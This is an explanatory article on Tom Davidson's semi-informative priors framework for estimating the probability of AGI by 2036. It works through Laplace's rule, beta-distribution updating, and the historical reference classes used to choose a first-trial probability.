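# The semi-informative priors framework for forecasting when AGI will be developed

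## The question and why Laplace's rule is not enough

The semi-informative priors framework is a method for estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Tom Davidson introduced it in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a long report that Open Philanthropy published on March 25, 2021. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, counted the risks from advanced AI among its main concerns and wanted to estimate how soon such systems might appear. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra was already working on that question by estimating how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently powerful system and when anyone could afford it. Davidson chose a deliberately cruder method. He treated the decades of AI research as a series of failed attempts to build AGI and estimated how likely the next attempts were to succeed, given that record and how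 long comparable projects have taken.

He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A single system could meet the definition, and so could a collection of narrower systems that together cover the tasks. A program that matched human experts but cost a thousand times their wages would not count.

Most of the results concern the end of 2036. Davidson chose that date so that readers could compare his estimate with one by Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of 1% or more.

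Karnofsky's and Davidson's forecasts both run to 2036, but they cover different events and different lengths of time. Karnofsky's forecast is about transformative AI, which he defines as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI would probably be transformative, but a system that lacked many human abilities could also cause such a transition by speeding up science. Davidson's pr(AGI by 2036) is the probability that someone develops AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had by the end of 2020, so it covers 16 years where Karnofsky's forecast covered 20. The same person could therefore consistently give a lower probability for Davidson's question than for Karnofsky's.

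### The view from isolation

Davidson frames the problem with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which people usually treat as the start of the field of AI. Once a year, this person receives a short update on the inputs to AI research (researcher-years and computation) and learns that nobody has built AGI yet. They hear nothing about chess programs, language models, or which problems researchers now consider solved. Davidson asks what probability of AGI by some future year would be reasonable for this person to hold in 2021.

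A forecaster in isolation would still have some general knowledge. AGI is an explicit goal of a well-funded scientific field, and such fields have reached some very ambitious goals within a few decades. But AGI would change work and society enormously, and changes of that size are rare in history. Each consideration places AGI in a different reference class, a set of past cases that resemble it, and the first class suggests a higher probability of AGI than the second.

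Forecasting from past cases in this way is called taking the outside view, a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the shorter post that accompanied the report, Davidson admits to stretching the term slightly, since he also gives weight to fairly loose analogies. The opposite approach, the inside view, maps out the steps that lead to AGI and estimates how long each will take. Cotra's work on computation takes this approach, as does any attempt to judge how far today's best systems fall short of AGI. Davidson doesn't object to such work, but he worries that it depends on hard judgements about complicated matters, and that a forecaster can be wrong about which steps AGI requires.

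Davidson wants the outside view to supply a starting point, or prior, which is roughly a probability that someone holds before considering some body of evidence and then revises in light of it. His prior already takes into account the failure to build AGI by 2020, but nothing else that people know about AI. He concedes that, for some people, the evidence this leaves out is the most important there is. His probabilities are degrees of belief that a reasonable person might hold, and he does not claim that there is an objective chance of AGI for him to measure.

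### Laplace and the sunrise

The simplest way to estimate the chance of success from only a record of failures dates from the eighteenth century. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far. The share of past days with a sunrise doesn't answer this, because it is 100% however small N is, and three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth.

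Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same fixed chance of a sunrise, p, whose value the observer does not know. To express that ignorance he spread belief evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1, so that p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. The average of p at this stage is 1/2, and that is the observer's probability for the first sunrise. Then the evidence comes in. By Bayes' rule, each sunrise multiplies the weight on every candidate value of p by the probability which that value gave to a sunrise, namely p itself. High values gain and low values lose. After N sunrises and no failures, the average has moved to:

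(N + 1) / (N + 2)

The observer therefore starts at 1/2, moves to 2/3 after one sunrise and to 3/4 after two, and never reaches 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives the same result as adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, and then taking the fraction of days with a sunrise. Davidson credits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with this idea of "virtual observations" and builds on it later.

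For AGI the streak consists of failures, so the formula turns over: after n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Counting from the end of 1956 to the end of 2020 gives 64 failed years. The chance of AGI in 2021 is then 1/66, about 1.5%. If 2021 fails as well, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on down to 1/81 for 2036. To cover the whole period, multiply the chances that each year fails:

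65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

Nearly everything cancels, because each denominator reappears as the next numerator. The chance of AGI by 2036 is what remains, 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. (The last factor appears as 81/82 in Davidson's full report, which is one year too many. Davidson's shorter post has the product right.)

Fallenstein and Mennen had already used Laplace's rule to argue for a closely related distribution over the date of AGI, and people on the Effective Altruism Forum had mentioned the rule in informal discussions of the subject. The calculation is appealing because it seems to need no opinions about AI.

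### What goes wrong

If the same calculation starts at the beginning of AI research, before any trial has failed, n is 0 and the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year. The chance of failing in each of the first ten years is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the chance of success within ten years is 91%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, on this reasoning, the people at Dartmouth should have been 91% confident of AGI within the decade. Even someone who knows nothing about AI can see that this is too high, because hardly any highly ambitious research projects succeed that fast.

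Laplace's rule was far too optimistic about AGI in 1956, and the 64 years of failure since then haven't corrected it enough. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come so far. But we also know that projects like this usually take a long time, and we can account for that by starting with a lower chance in the first year. With the same 64 failures, a first-year chance of 1/100 gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/300 gives 4%. Laplace's rule gives 20%, so at least half of that comes from a starting assumption that no one would defend.

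Laplace's rule implies roughly that whatever has gone on for some length of time will go on for about as long again. After 64 years without AGI, for example, it gives even odds of another 65 without success. Davidson illustrates the problem with a new building that has been standing for a month. The rule implies that it will probably stand for only about another month, which is unreasonable because we know how long buildings last. The rule works only where the length of the streak is our main reason for expecting it to continue, and we know more than that about an ambitious technology, as we do about a building. After the same number of failed years, the rule would give the same forecast for building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat as it does for AGI.

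Other standard priors for expressing ignorance also give implausible results. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight than Laplace's on values of p close to 0 and close to 1, still gives an 82% probability of AGI in the first ten years. The Haldane prior errs in the opposite direction, since after one failed year it implies that AGI will certainly never arrive.

Davidson also objects that the rule's early forecasts depend on how one slices up time. Nothing in the problem makes a year the natural length for a trial. With two-year trials the chance of AGI in the first ten years falls to 83%, and with monthly trials it rises to 99%, since there are now 120 trials and the very first month gets a 50% chance all to itself. This objection does less damage to the 2036 figure than one might expect. Applying the rule to each unit gives the following:

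| Length of one trial | Trials in the first ten years | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5 | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 10 | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 120 | 99% | 20.0% |

The last column barely changes because using a smaller unit multiplies the past failures and the future attempts by the same factor, and once there are many of both, only their ratio matters. The choice of unit therefore makes forecasts about the early years of a project unreliable, but the 20% forecast for 2036 is too high because the rule's starting probability is too high.

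Both problems can be solved by estimating the chance of success over a period of time and working backwards to the chance for the first trial, instead of letting the formula set it. The drawback is that someone has to make that estimate. Davidson uses the example of a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, which gives a first-trial chance of 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly trials. The monthly version has more trials, but each is less likely to succeed, and the two effects cancel.

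### The four inputs

Laplace's calculation fixed four things without argument, and Davidson makes each an input that the forecaster must choose. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, judged before observing any effort; Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. The number of virtual successes determines how much failed trials change that initial estimate, with fewer virtual successes producing larger updates; Laplace's rule uses one. Failed trials count from the regime start date, which is 1956 in the calculation above. The trial definition specifies one unit of effort, which can be a calendar year or a given percentage rise in researcher-years or in computation.

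Davidson varied one input at a time and left the others at Laplace's settings. Start dates between 1800 and 2000 gave probabilities of AGI by 2036 ranging from 7% to 43%. Changing the trial definition gave a range of 14% to 71%, with the highest figure when each researcher's year of work counted as a trial. Halving the virtual successes cut the probability from 20% to 11%, and lowering the first-trial probability as far as 1/10,000 cut it to roughly one in a thousand. He warns against trusting these figures, most of which still assume the absurd 50% first-trial probability. They do show that this input can lower the forecast more than any other, and its plausible values span several orders of magnitude. It is therefore the most important number in the model, and choosing it requires a judgment about how hard AGI is, which Laplace's rule seemed to avoid.

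Davidson calls a complete choice of the four inputs an update rule, and it determines a probability for every future date. When the forecaster picks the inputs using common sense and reference classes, the resulting forecast is a semi-informative prior. It uses more information than Laplace's rule, which assumes near-total ignorance, but much less than a specialist in AI would have.

Davidson says that the choices are highly subjective and that other people using the same framework would get different numbers. His central estimate is about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. It is a weighted combination of several update rules and does not account for how capable current AI systems are. Other inputs that he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

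## How the calculation works

In Davidson's model, as in Laplace's, every trial has the same chance, p, of producing AGI, and the outcome of one trial does not affect the next. Nobody knows the value of p, which reflects how hard AGI is to build. With one trial a year, AGI would take 20 years on average if p is 1/20 and 10,000 years if p is 1/10,000.

Epoch AI distinguishes p, which is fixed, from the forecaster's probability that the next trial succeeds, which changes as the forecaster learns about p. Suppose p is either 1/50 or 1/1000, and a forecaster in 1956 thinks the two equally likely. The forecaster's probability of success in the first year is then the average of the two, 1.05%. A run of 64 failed years has a 27% chance of happening if p is 1/50 and a 94% chance if p is 1/1000. After such a run, the forecaster should put 23% on 1/50 and 77% on 1/1000, which lowers the probability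 of success in the next year to 0.53%. This probability falls because the failures show that p was probably 1/1000 all along, not because AGI became harder to build.

### Spreading belief over every value of p

The full model lets p take any value between 0 and 1, so the forecaster needs a curve that shows how much belief each value gets. Davidson uses a beta distribution, a curve whose height at each value of p is proportional to:

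p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The numbers *a* and *b* set the curve's shape. When both are 1, the curve is flat, which is Laplace's uniform prior. When both are 1/2, it is the Jeffreys prior. The average value of *p* under the curve is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is also the success rate for *a* successes and *b* failures. Davidson therefore calls *a* the number of virtual successes and *b* the number of virtual failures. They don't have to be whole numbers.

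Beta distributions are easy to update. After a failed trial, Bayes' rule multiplies the height of the curve at each p by 1 − p, the chance of failure. This raises the second exponent by one and leaves the first unchanged, so the result is another beta distribution with b + 1 in place of b. Statisticians call a prior that keeps its form a conjugate prior. After n failures, the average value of p is a/(a + b + n).

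To get from here to Davidson's inputs, write v for the number of virtual successes and 1/N for the first-trial probability, so that N = 300 means a 1 in 300 chance that the first trial succeeds. Before any trials the average is v/(v + b), and this has to equal 1/N, so v + b = vN. Substituting that into the average after n failures, and dividing top and bottom by v, gives:

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

E(p), the expected value of p, is the forecaster's probability that the next trial succeeds. The denominator measures how hard AGI now looks. It is the sum of N, the difficulty the forecaster expected before anyone tried, and n/v, the difficulty the failures have added. With N = 2 and v = 1, the formula reduces to Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

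Little of this mathematics is new. Bernardo and Smith (1994), Raman (2000) and Huttegger (2017) had already proposed using beta distributions to generalise Laplace's rule. With one virtual success, the model is mathematically equivalent to a rule that Carnap called c*. In Carnap's rule, the first-trial probability is a proposition's "logical width", the fraction of possibilities in which it is true. Davidson found no earlier work that treated the start date and the definition of a trial as inputs to choose, although he says he searched only briefly.

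### What virtual successes measure

The number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster is about the difficulty of AGI before the trials begin. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, one virtual success comes with 99 virtual failures, for a total of 100 imaginary observations. A hundred real failures double that total, which halves the estimated probability of success on the next trial to 1/200. Ten virtual successes come with 990 virtual failures, so the same hundred real failures increase the total by only a tenth, and the estimate falls only to 1/110. A tenth of a virtual success comes with 9.9 virtual failures, so the hundred real failures raise the total from 10 to 110, and the estimate drops to 1/1100.

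These settings represent different beliefs about how hard AGI is. With ten virtual successes, the curve peaks close to 1/100, which suits someone with good reason to think AGI is about that hard and not much harder or easier. With one, the curve is highest at zero and falls from there, so very small values of p are plausible from the start. With a tenth of a virtual success, most of the probability is very close to 0 and the rest is spread thinly over values well above 1/100. This suits someone who thinks AGI must be either fairly easy or extremely hard, and who could therefore largely rule out "easy" after some decades of failure.

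Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser, two philosophers who reviewed the report, suggested linking the number of virtual successes to reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class of projects that had all taken about the same effort, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and should use many. If AGI resembles several classes that differ from each other, and the projects within each class also differ, the forecaster should use few. Davidson thinks the second description fits better. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

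Davidson measures confidence by the number of virtual successes rather than the total number of virtual observations, because the same total has very different effects at different first-trial probabilities. Twenty virtual observations with a first-trial probability of 1/2 include ten virtual successes, and ten failures then lower the estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. Twenty virtual observations with a first-trial probability of 1/500 include only 0.04 of a virtual success. Ten failures then lower the estimate from 1/500 to 1/750, which is a large change in response to an expected result. With ten virtual successes in both cases, the second estimate falls only to 1/501.

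### From the next year to 2036

With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n), and the chance that it fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does fail, n goes up by one, and so on for each trial after it. The chance that the next m trials all fail is therefore:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

As in Laplace's calculation, each denominator cancels with the numerator that follows it. This leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1) as the chance that all m trials fail, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

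m / (N + n + m − 1)

For trials of one calendar year, Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, which he bases on how long other ambitious research has taken. From 1957 to 2020 there were 64 failed years, and 16 more run to the end of 2036:

16 / (300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%

Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, an input to the calculation, is about a third of 1%. Epoch AI's explainer mistakenly gives it as 4%, which is the calculation's forecast for 2036 (more precisely, 4.2%). His headline figure of 8% is higher mainly because he also counts trials in researcher-years and in computation, both of which have been growing quickly.

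A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success means 299 virtual failures. These, the 64 real failures and the 16 years still to come add up to 379. The chance of success in those 16 years is their share of the total, or 16/379.

The formula also shows how much past failures to develop AGI lower the estimated probability. The third column below applies the formula to the first 16 years of research, before any failures, and the last column applies it to the 16 years after 2020.

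| First-trial probability | Chance of success in 2021 | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years of research | Chance of AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the six decades without AGI since 1956 take less than one percentage point off the probability of AGI by 2036. With 1/1000, they take off about a tenth of a point. The model therefore gives a very low probability of AGI by 2036 only if the starting probability was already very low.

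The failures lower the forecast much more when the first-trial probability is high. Because the 64 failures stay in the denominator, the forecast can't go above 16/80, or 20%, however high the first-trial probability is. Laplace's rule gives a forecast just below that limit. Davidson notes that doubling a very small first-trial probability roughly doubles the forecast (going from 1/1000 to 1/500 raises it from 1.5% to 2.8%), while doubling a larger one raises the forecast by a smaller factor (going from 1/100 to 1/50 raises it from 8.9% to 12%).

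### Why pessimists learn less from failure

Davidson explains this with an example about rain. You arrive in a country you know little about, and the first ten days are dry. With one virtual success, an initial estimate of a 1/2 chance of rain on any given day falls to 1/12, while an initial estimate of 1/50 falls to 1/60. The first estimate falls by five-sixths and the second by only one-sixth, because ten dry days are much more surprising if you expected rain every other day than if you expected it every couple of months.

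Each halving of the estimate takes twice as many failures as the one before. With one virtual success, 100 failures lower the estimate from 1/100 to 1/200, and another 200 lower it to 1/400. With half a virtual success, each failure counts twice as much, so the same two halvings take 50 and then 100 failures.

Seeing past failures can have the same effect as starting with a lower estimate. If one forecaster starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures, and another starts at 1/20 and has seen none, both now put the chance of success in the next trial at 1/20, provided each uses one virtual success. After ten more failures, both will put it at 1/30. Davidson describes them as indistinguishable for practical purposes, since their beliefs about p are the same beta distribution and they will respond identically to new evidence. Someone who thinks the count should begin long before 1956 can therefore keep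 1956 as the start date and use a lower first-trial probability.

### Why the size of a trial stops mattering

Under Laplace's rule, the forecast depends on the length chosen for a trial. Fixing the chance of success over a set period of time removes this problem, and this is easy to check with the formula.

For a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years, yearly trials require 20/(N + 19) = 10%, so N is 181, and monthly trials require 240/(N + 239) = 10%, so N is 2161. The forecasts for 2036 are then:

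Yearly trials: 16 / (181 + 64 + 15) = 16/260 ≈ 6.2%

Monthly trials: 192 / (2161 + 768 + 191) = 192/3120 ≈ 6.2%

The two fractions are exactly equal because fixing the 20-year chance makes the virtual failures grow by a factor of 12 (from 180 to 2160), just as the past failures and future trials do. Laplace's rule always has one virtual failure, whatever the unit, so the proportions change. With other numbers of virtual successes, the match is only approximate. Davidson reports that the forecast for 2036 stays the same to two significant figures as long as more than five trials have occurred since the start date and more than five will occur by 2036.

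This applies only to dividing the same quantity more or less finely. Switching from calendar years to researcher-years can change the forecast a good deal, because researcher-years may accumulate faster in some periods than in others.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

The 4.2% is a conditional probability: it takes for granted that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. A forecaster in 1956 who used the same inputs would have given a different figure for the same 16 years, since at that point AGI might still have arrived earlier. That forecaster's probabilities are unconditional, and with a first-trial probability of 1/300 they divide up the future like this:

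- a 17.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2020;
- a 3.5% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036;
- a 78.9% chance of AGI after 2036 (the model in this simple form gives no weight to AGI being impossible).

As calculated from 1956, the probability that AGI is first developed between 2021 and 2036 is 3.5%, and the probability that it is not developed by the end of 2020 is 82.4%. When 2020 ends without AGI, the probability for 2021 to 2036 therefore rises to 3.5/82.4, or 4.2%. It rises even though the years of failure are evidence that AGI is hard and lower the estimate of p, because they also rule out AGI having arrived before 2021.

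For a single trial, the unconditional probability is the chance that every earlier trial fails multiplied by the chance that this one then succeeds. With one virtual success, the probability that the first success comes on trial k is:

P(k) = (N − 1)/(N + k − 2) × 1/(N + k − 1)

The year in which AGI is first developed follows a beta-geometric distribution. When N is 300, this distribution gives a 0.23% probability for 2021, the 65th trial. The conditional probability for that year, given that the first 64 trials failed, is 1/364, or 0.27%.

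P(k) is highest for the first trial and then falls, because later trials happen only if the earlier ones fail, and each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of the next trial's chance of success. The fall is slow when N is large. When the total chance of success reaches 50%, P(k) has dropped to about a quarter of its initial value. This distribution can't represent the belief that AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070 and is unlikely before or after. It also overstates the chance of success in the first few years of a field, when researchers have hardly had time to develop AGI. Davidson deals with the early years separately, using models in which AGI requires several achievements.

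### The median and the long tail

Setting n to 0 and m to N − 1 in the formula for the next m trials gives (N − 1)/(2N − 2), which equals one half. So with one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives a 50% chance of success within N − 1 trials. Davidson considers this a practical reason to use one virtual success, because it lets people translate a first-trial probability into a typical waiting time. With half a virtual success, the chance of success within about N trials is 42%.

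For N = 300, the framework gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2255 when calculated from the end of 1956, and by 2383 when calculated from the end of 2020. Each year without AGI makes that date two years later, because one year has passed and the remaining wait for a 50% chance is a year longer.

Beyond the median, the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived falls very slowly. The table gives that probability for a first-trial probability of 1/300. In the last column, the forecaster is certain that p is 1/300 and never revises it, so the distribution is geometric. The model approaches this limit as the number of virtual successes grows.

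| Years of effort without AGI | One virtual success | Half a virtual success | p known to be 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 58% | 37% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% | 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 17% | under 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 12% | under 0.0001% |
| 150,000 | 0.2% | 3% | under 0.0001% |

(The report's own table has 0.02% for 150,000 years with one virtual success, which is ten times too small, and the rows after it contain the same slip.)

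The long tail comes from uncertainty about p. If p might be tiny, success might take thousands of years. The forecaster in the last column, who is certain of p, would still put the chance of success next year at 1/300 after 10,000 years of failure, which Davidson thinks is unreasonable. With one virtual success, the chance would be 1/10,300. A normal distribution over the arrival date is even worse, as Fallenstein and Mennen observed, because its tail is so thin that each extra year of failure makes success the following year look more likely.

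When n/v is much larger than N, the first-trial probability has almost no effect. The estimate is close to v/n, and the distribution over the remaining wait approaches a Pareto (power-law) distribution. Davidson checked the Pareto result by simulation but did not prove it. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure equals the chance in the next year after one year of failure. That is reasonable for a project that has already gone on far longer than anyone expected, but not for a new one. With N = 300, the framework gives 8.4% for the first chance and 0.3% for the second. AGI research, with 64 failures and an N of 300, is far from the Pareto tail, so the choice of N still largely decides the forecast.

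The long tail also makes the model a poor fit for forecasters who are confident of an upper limit. In Davidson's example, a forecaster knows that AGI will take more than 10²⁰ floating-point operations (the basic unit of computation) and is 90% confident that it will take no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase counts as one trial, this range contains 20 trials. To leave only 10% of the probability beyond the twentieth, the forecaster needs a first-trial probability of about 31%. That puts more than half of the probability in the first three tenfold increases and more than three-quarters in the first nine, although nothing in the forecaster's beliefs favours the low end. In such cases, Davidson recommends a distribution that gives every tenfold increase between the two limits the same probability.

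## Historical evidence for the first-trial probability

A forecaster has to choose the first-trial probability before any trial has failed, so it can't come from the record of AI research. Davidson therefore uses the history of other projects. He lists reference classes that bear on how hard AGI might be, works out the first-trial probability each would justify, and weights the results by how relevant he thinks each class is to AGI.

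He usually starts from the chance of success within 50 or 100 years, which is easier to judge from history than the chance for a single year, and works backwards with the formula for m trials. If a forecaster thinks that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within the first 100 years of research, then:

100 / (N + 99) = 0.25, so N + 99 = 400 and N = 301

Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability is about 1/300. Dividing 25% by 100 would give 1/400, which is too low for the first year because the yearly chance falls with each failure.

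Davidson illustrates the whole procedure with invented numbers:

- If a quarter of hard computer science problems fall within 20 years, the first-trial probability should be about 1/61.
- If developments that automate as much work as AGI would come less than once a century, it should be below 1/100.
- If ambitious research fields have a better than 5% chance of reaching their goal in 50 years, it should be above roughly 1/950.

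Someone who sees AGI as a large collection of computer science problems rather than a single one might give 1/61 little weight and choose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Davidson later adopts the same range based on real cases, which suggests that it is wide enough to fit many readings of history.

Davidson considers all four of his arguments fairly weak, and he spent most of his effort on the framework rather than on collecting data. He chose the four reference classes because he could get numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant, and he tried to include some that would raise the estimate and some that would lower it. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from any of his numbers by a factor of three or more.

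### Technologies that research fields set out to build

Davidson most trusts the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to develop. He calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. A supplement to the report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, argues that AGI qualifies. The proposal for the Dartmouth conference already described machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. About forty organisations were working on AGI when Davidson wrote it, and one of them, DeepMind, had spent $483 million in 2018. The human brain also shows that general intelligence can exist, though not whether anything non-biological can have it.

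Ideally, he would have measured how often such fields succeed. Instead he lists successes, as a prompt for the reader's judgement:

| Achievement | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam: from the first commercial engine to 80% of power in the US | 1712–1860 | 148 |
| Solar power: from the first panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| Genetics: from not knowing what DNA does to sequencing, synthesising and editing it | 1927–2020 | 93 |
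| Chemistry: from Lavoisier's definition of an element to Mendeleev's periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| Physics: from before the discovery of the electron to the standard model | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Computing: from the first general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
| Aviation: from before controlled flight to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900–1969 | 69 |
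| Antibiotics: from folk remedies to most of the classes now in use | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| Genetics: from not knowing what DNA does to understanding how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927–1957 | 30 |
| Nuclear physics: from not knowing about the strong force to the atom bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 |

The supplement has ten entries, but the one on DNA covers two achievements. Counting them separately gives eleven cases with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78, which match the averages Davidson reports.

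These durations depend heavily on the start and end points chosen. The entries on steam, solar power and computing begin with a working machine and measure how long it took to spread. AGI, as Davidson defines it, would count as developed once programs could do the work as cheaply as people, even if hardly anyone used them yet. Other entries begin before anyone was pursuing the goal. The standard model entry starts in 1895, when nobody was trying to complete such a model because physicists had not yet discovered the electron. The atom bomb took 15 years if counted from when physicists knew nothing of the strong force, but only a few years as a deliberate project. The list therefore shows that research can achieve enormous things in decades, but it is poor evidence about how long researchers take to reach a goal they have set.

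*Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* contains three values that Davidson draws from this history.

Davidson's lower bound for the first-trial probability is 1/3000. Given what research has achieved in other fields, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of AGI below 3% for the first 100 years of sustained effort, or below 1% for the first 30. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives 3.2% over 100 years and 1.0% over 30. He thinks the true floor is probably nearer 1/1000, and the shorter post uses a similar floor, a 5% chance in the first 50 years.

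His optimistic estimate is 1/50. If AGI took about as long as the average case on the list, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50, and he uses the top of that range for someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker successes. A forecaster who started from 1/50 in 1956 would have given AGI a 57% chance of arriving by 2020, so its failure to arrive would have been mildly surprising but would not have discredited the estimate.

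He used the conservative estimate, 1/300, as his central value. He has several reasons for going below what the list suggests. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on it. AGI may also take the form of thousands of specialised systems, as Eric Drexler proposed in 2019, and covering every human task with such systems could require many separate breakthroughs and more than a century. And research may do better when people explore a new area freely than when they pursue a goal fixed in advance, in which case AI research might produce something transformative that isn't AGI.

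The most serious problem is selection bias. Davidson chose these cases because they succeeded, and he left out the many research efforts that failed. In 1956 nobody could have known whether AGI research would succeed or fail. Davidson responds by cutting the first-trial probability by a factor of three.

He doesn't derive the factor of three from a count of failures, but it would be about right if there were two comparable failures for every success. Eleven successful projects that each took 78 years give one success per 78 years of effort. Including 22 more projects that failed after 78 years lowers the rate to one success per 234 years. If there were ten failures for every success, the correction would have to be a factor of eleven, and 1/300 would be too high.

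*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives two reasons to think AGI resembles the successes. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field keeps working on AGI throughout it, and researchers would probably abandon a hopeless goal before many such years had passed. Second, experts consider AGI feasible, which they would not say of many failed projects. The argument from persistence is sound but limited, because fields can persist for a long time without succeeding, as fusion power shows. The argument from expert opinion fits poorly with the thought experiment of an isolated forecaster. Davidson cites surveys from 2017 and later, and the experts who answered them had presumably noticed how much AI had improved, which the isolated forecaster isn't supposed to know.

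Removing the bias would require choosing a set of projects without regard to how they turned out and then following them all. A dataset on ten ambitious technologies, described in *Overview*, goes part of the way. It includes fusion reactors, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and AI up to its first "winter", so it isn't limited to finished projects, and it codes 30 possible influences for each field year by year over about a century. But the dataset was designed to study how young fields survive, and its main milestone is the year in which a field became self-sustaining and was no longer likely to disappear suddenly. A field can pass that point and never build what it set out to build, so the dataset can't replace Davidson's guess about the ratio of failures to successes.

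### Other technologies under development in 2020

If AGI deserves a sizeable probability because a scientific field is trying to build it, so do other technologies that scientific fields are trying to build. Davidson uses this implication to test his method. Suppose ten fields were working on transformative technologies in 2020, and all had begun in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/50. Each would have an 8% chance of success between 2021 and 2030, so the expected number of transformative technologies in that decade would be 0.8. Such developments have been far rarer than that, so a method that led to this forecast would be suspect for AGI as well as for the others.

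To avoid such results, he caps the first-trial probability. He assumes there are ten of these technologies. His cap is 1/100 if one expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, and 1/300 if one expects fewer than 0.25.

An expected 0.5 successes among ten technologies over the decade gives each a 5% chance, or about 1/200 a year. That is each field's chance now, after all its failures so far, so its first-trial probability would have been higher. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a century of failure. One of 1/300 falls to 1/400, the yearly chance that corresponds to 0.25 expected successes. The caps of 1/100 and 1/300 therefore fit fields with about a century of work behind them. For a field with 64 failed years, like AI, the same expectations would give slightly lower caps of about 1/127 and 1/327.

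The number of technologies matters more. If the list had twenty technologies instead of ten, an expectation of 0.5 successes would be enough to require the stricter cap. The length of the list depends on how much a technology must change the world to count as transformative, and on how seriously a field must be pursuing it. The caps apply to the average technology on the list, so a forecaster could keep the expected number of successes low and still give AGI a high probability if there were some reason to think AGI was easier than the other nine.

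Davidson considers this test highly relevant in principle, because nobody should trust a method that gives absurd forecasts in other areas. In practice, he gives very little weight to the precise numbers and calls the reference class weakly informative. The stricter cap still deserves some attention because his central estimate of 1/300 is right at that limit, so a forecaster who accepted the cap could not use a higher estimate.

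### Developments that transformed work and society

Some people doubt that AGI will come soon because it would change so much. Davidson thinks this doubt has some merit, since the size of a technology's impact is some evidence of how hard it is to develop, and he tries to quantify it. An estimate of how often developments transform work and society would set an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI, because AGI is only one of the developments that could do so.

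In the shorter post, Davidson names two good candidates for such developments: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two developments in about 10,000 years is a rate of about one every 5,000 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/5000, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only 0.3%.

This treats every year alike, although far more technological progress happened in 1956 than in a typical year of the Stone Age. Davidson therefore assumes that the chance of a transformative development in a given year is proportional to the amount of technological progress in that year. Recent years then get much more of the probability, and the upper bound becomes 1/130, which corresponds to a 7.7% chance of AGI by 2036. (In the shorter post he rounds this up to 9%, the figure for 1/100.)

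The assumption raises the bound almost fortyfold, so the bound depends far more on it than on the two historical cases. In the simplest version of the calculation, a year's chance is twice its share of all technological progress to date, because there have been two transformative developments. A yearly chance of 1/130 therefore implies that a single modern year contributes about 1/260 of all progress to date. That share isn't obviously wrong, but technological progress over ten thousand years is hard to measure, and halving the share would lower the bound to 1/260.

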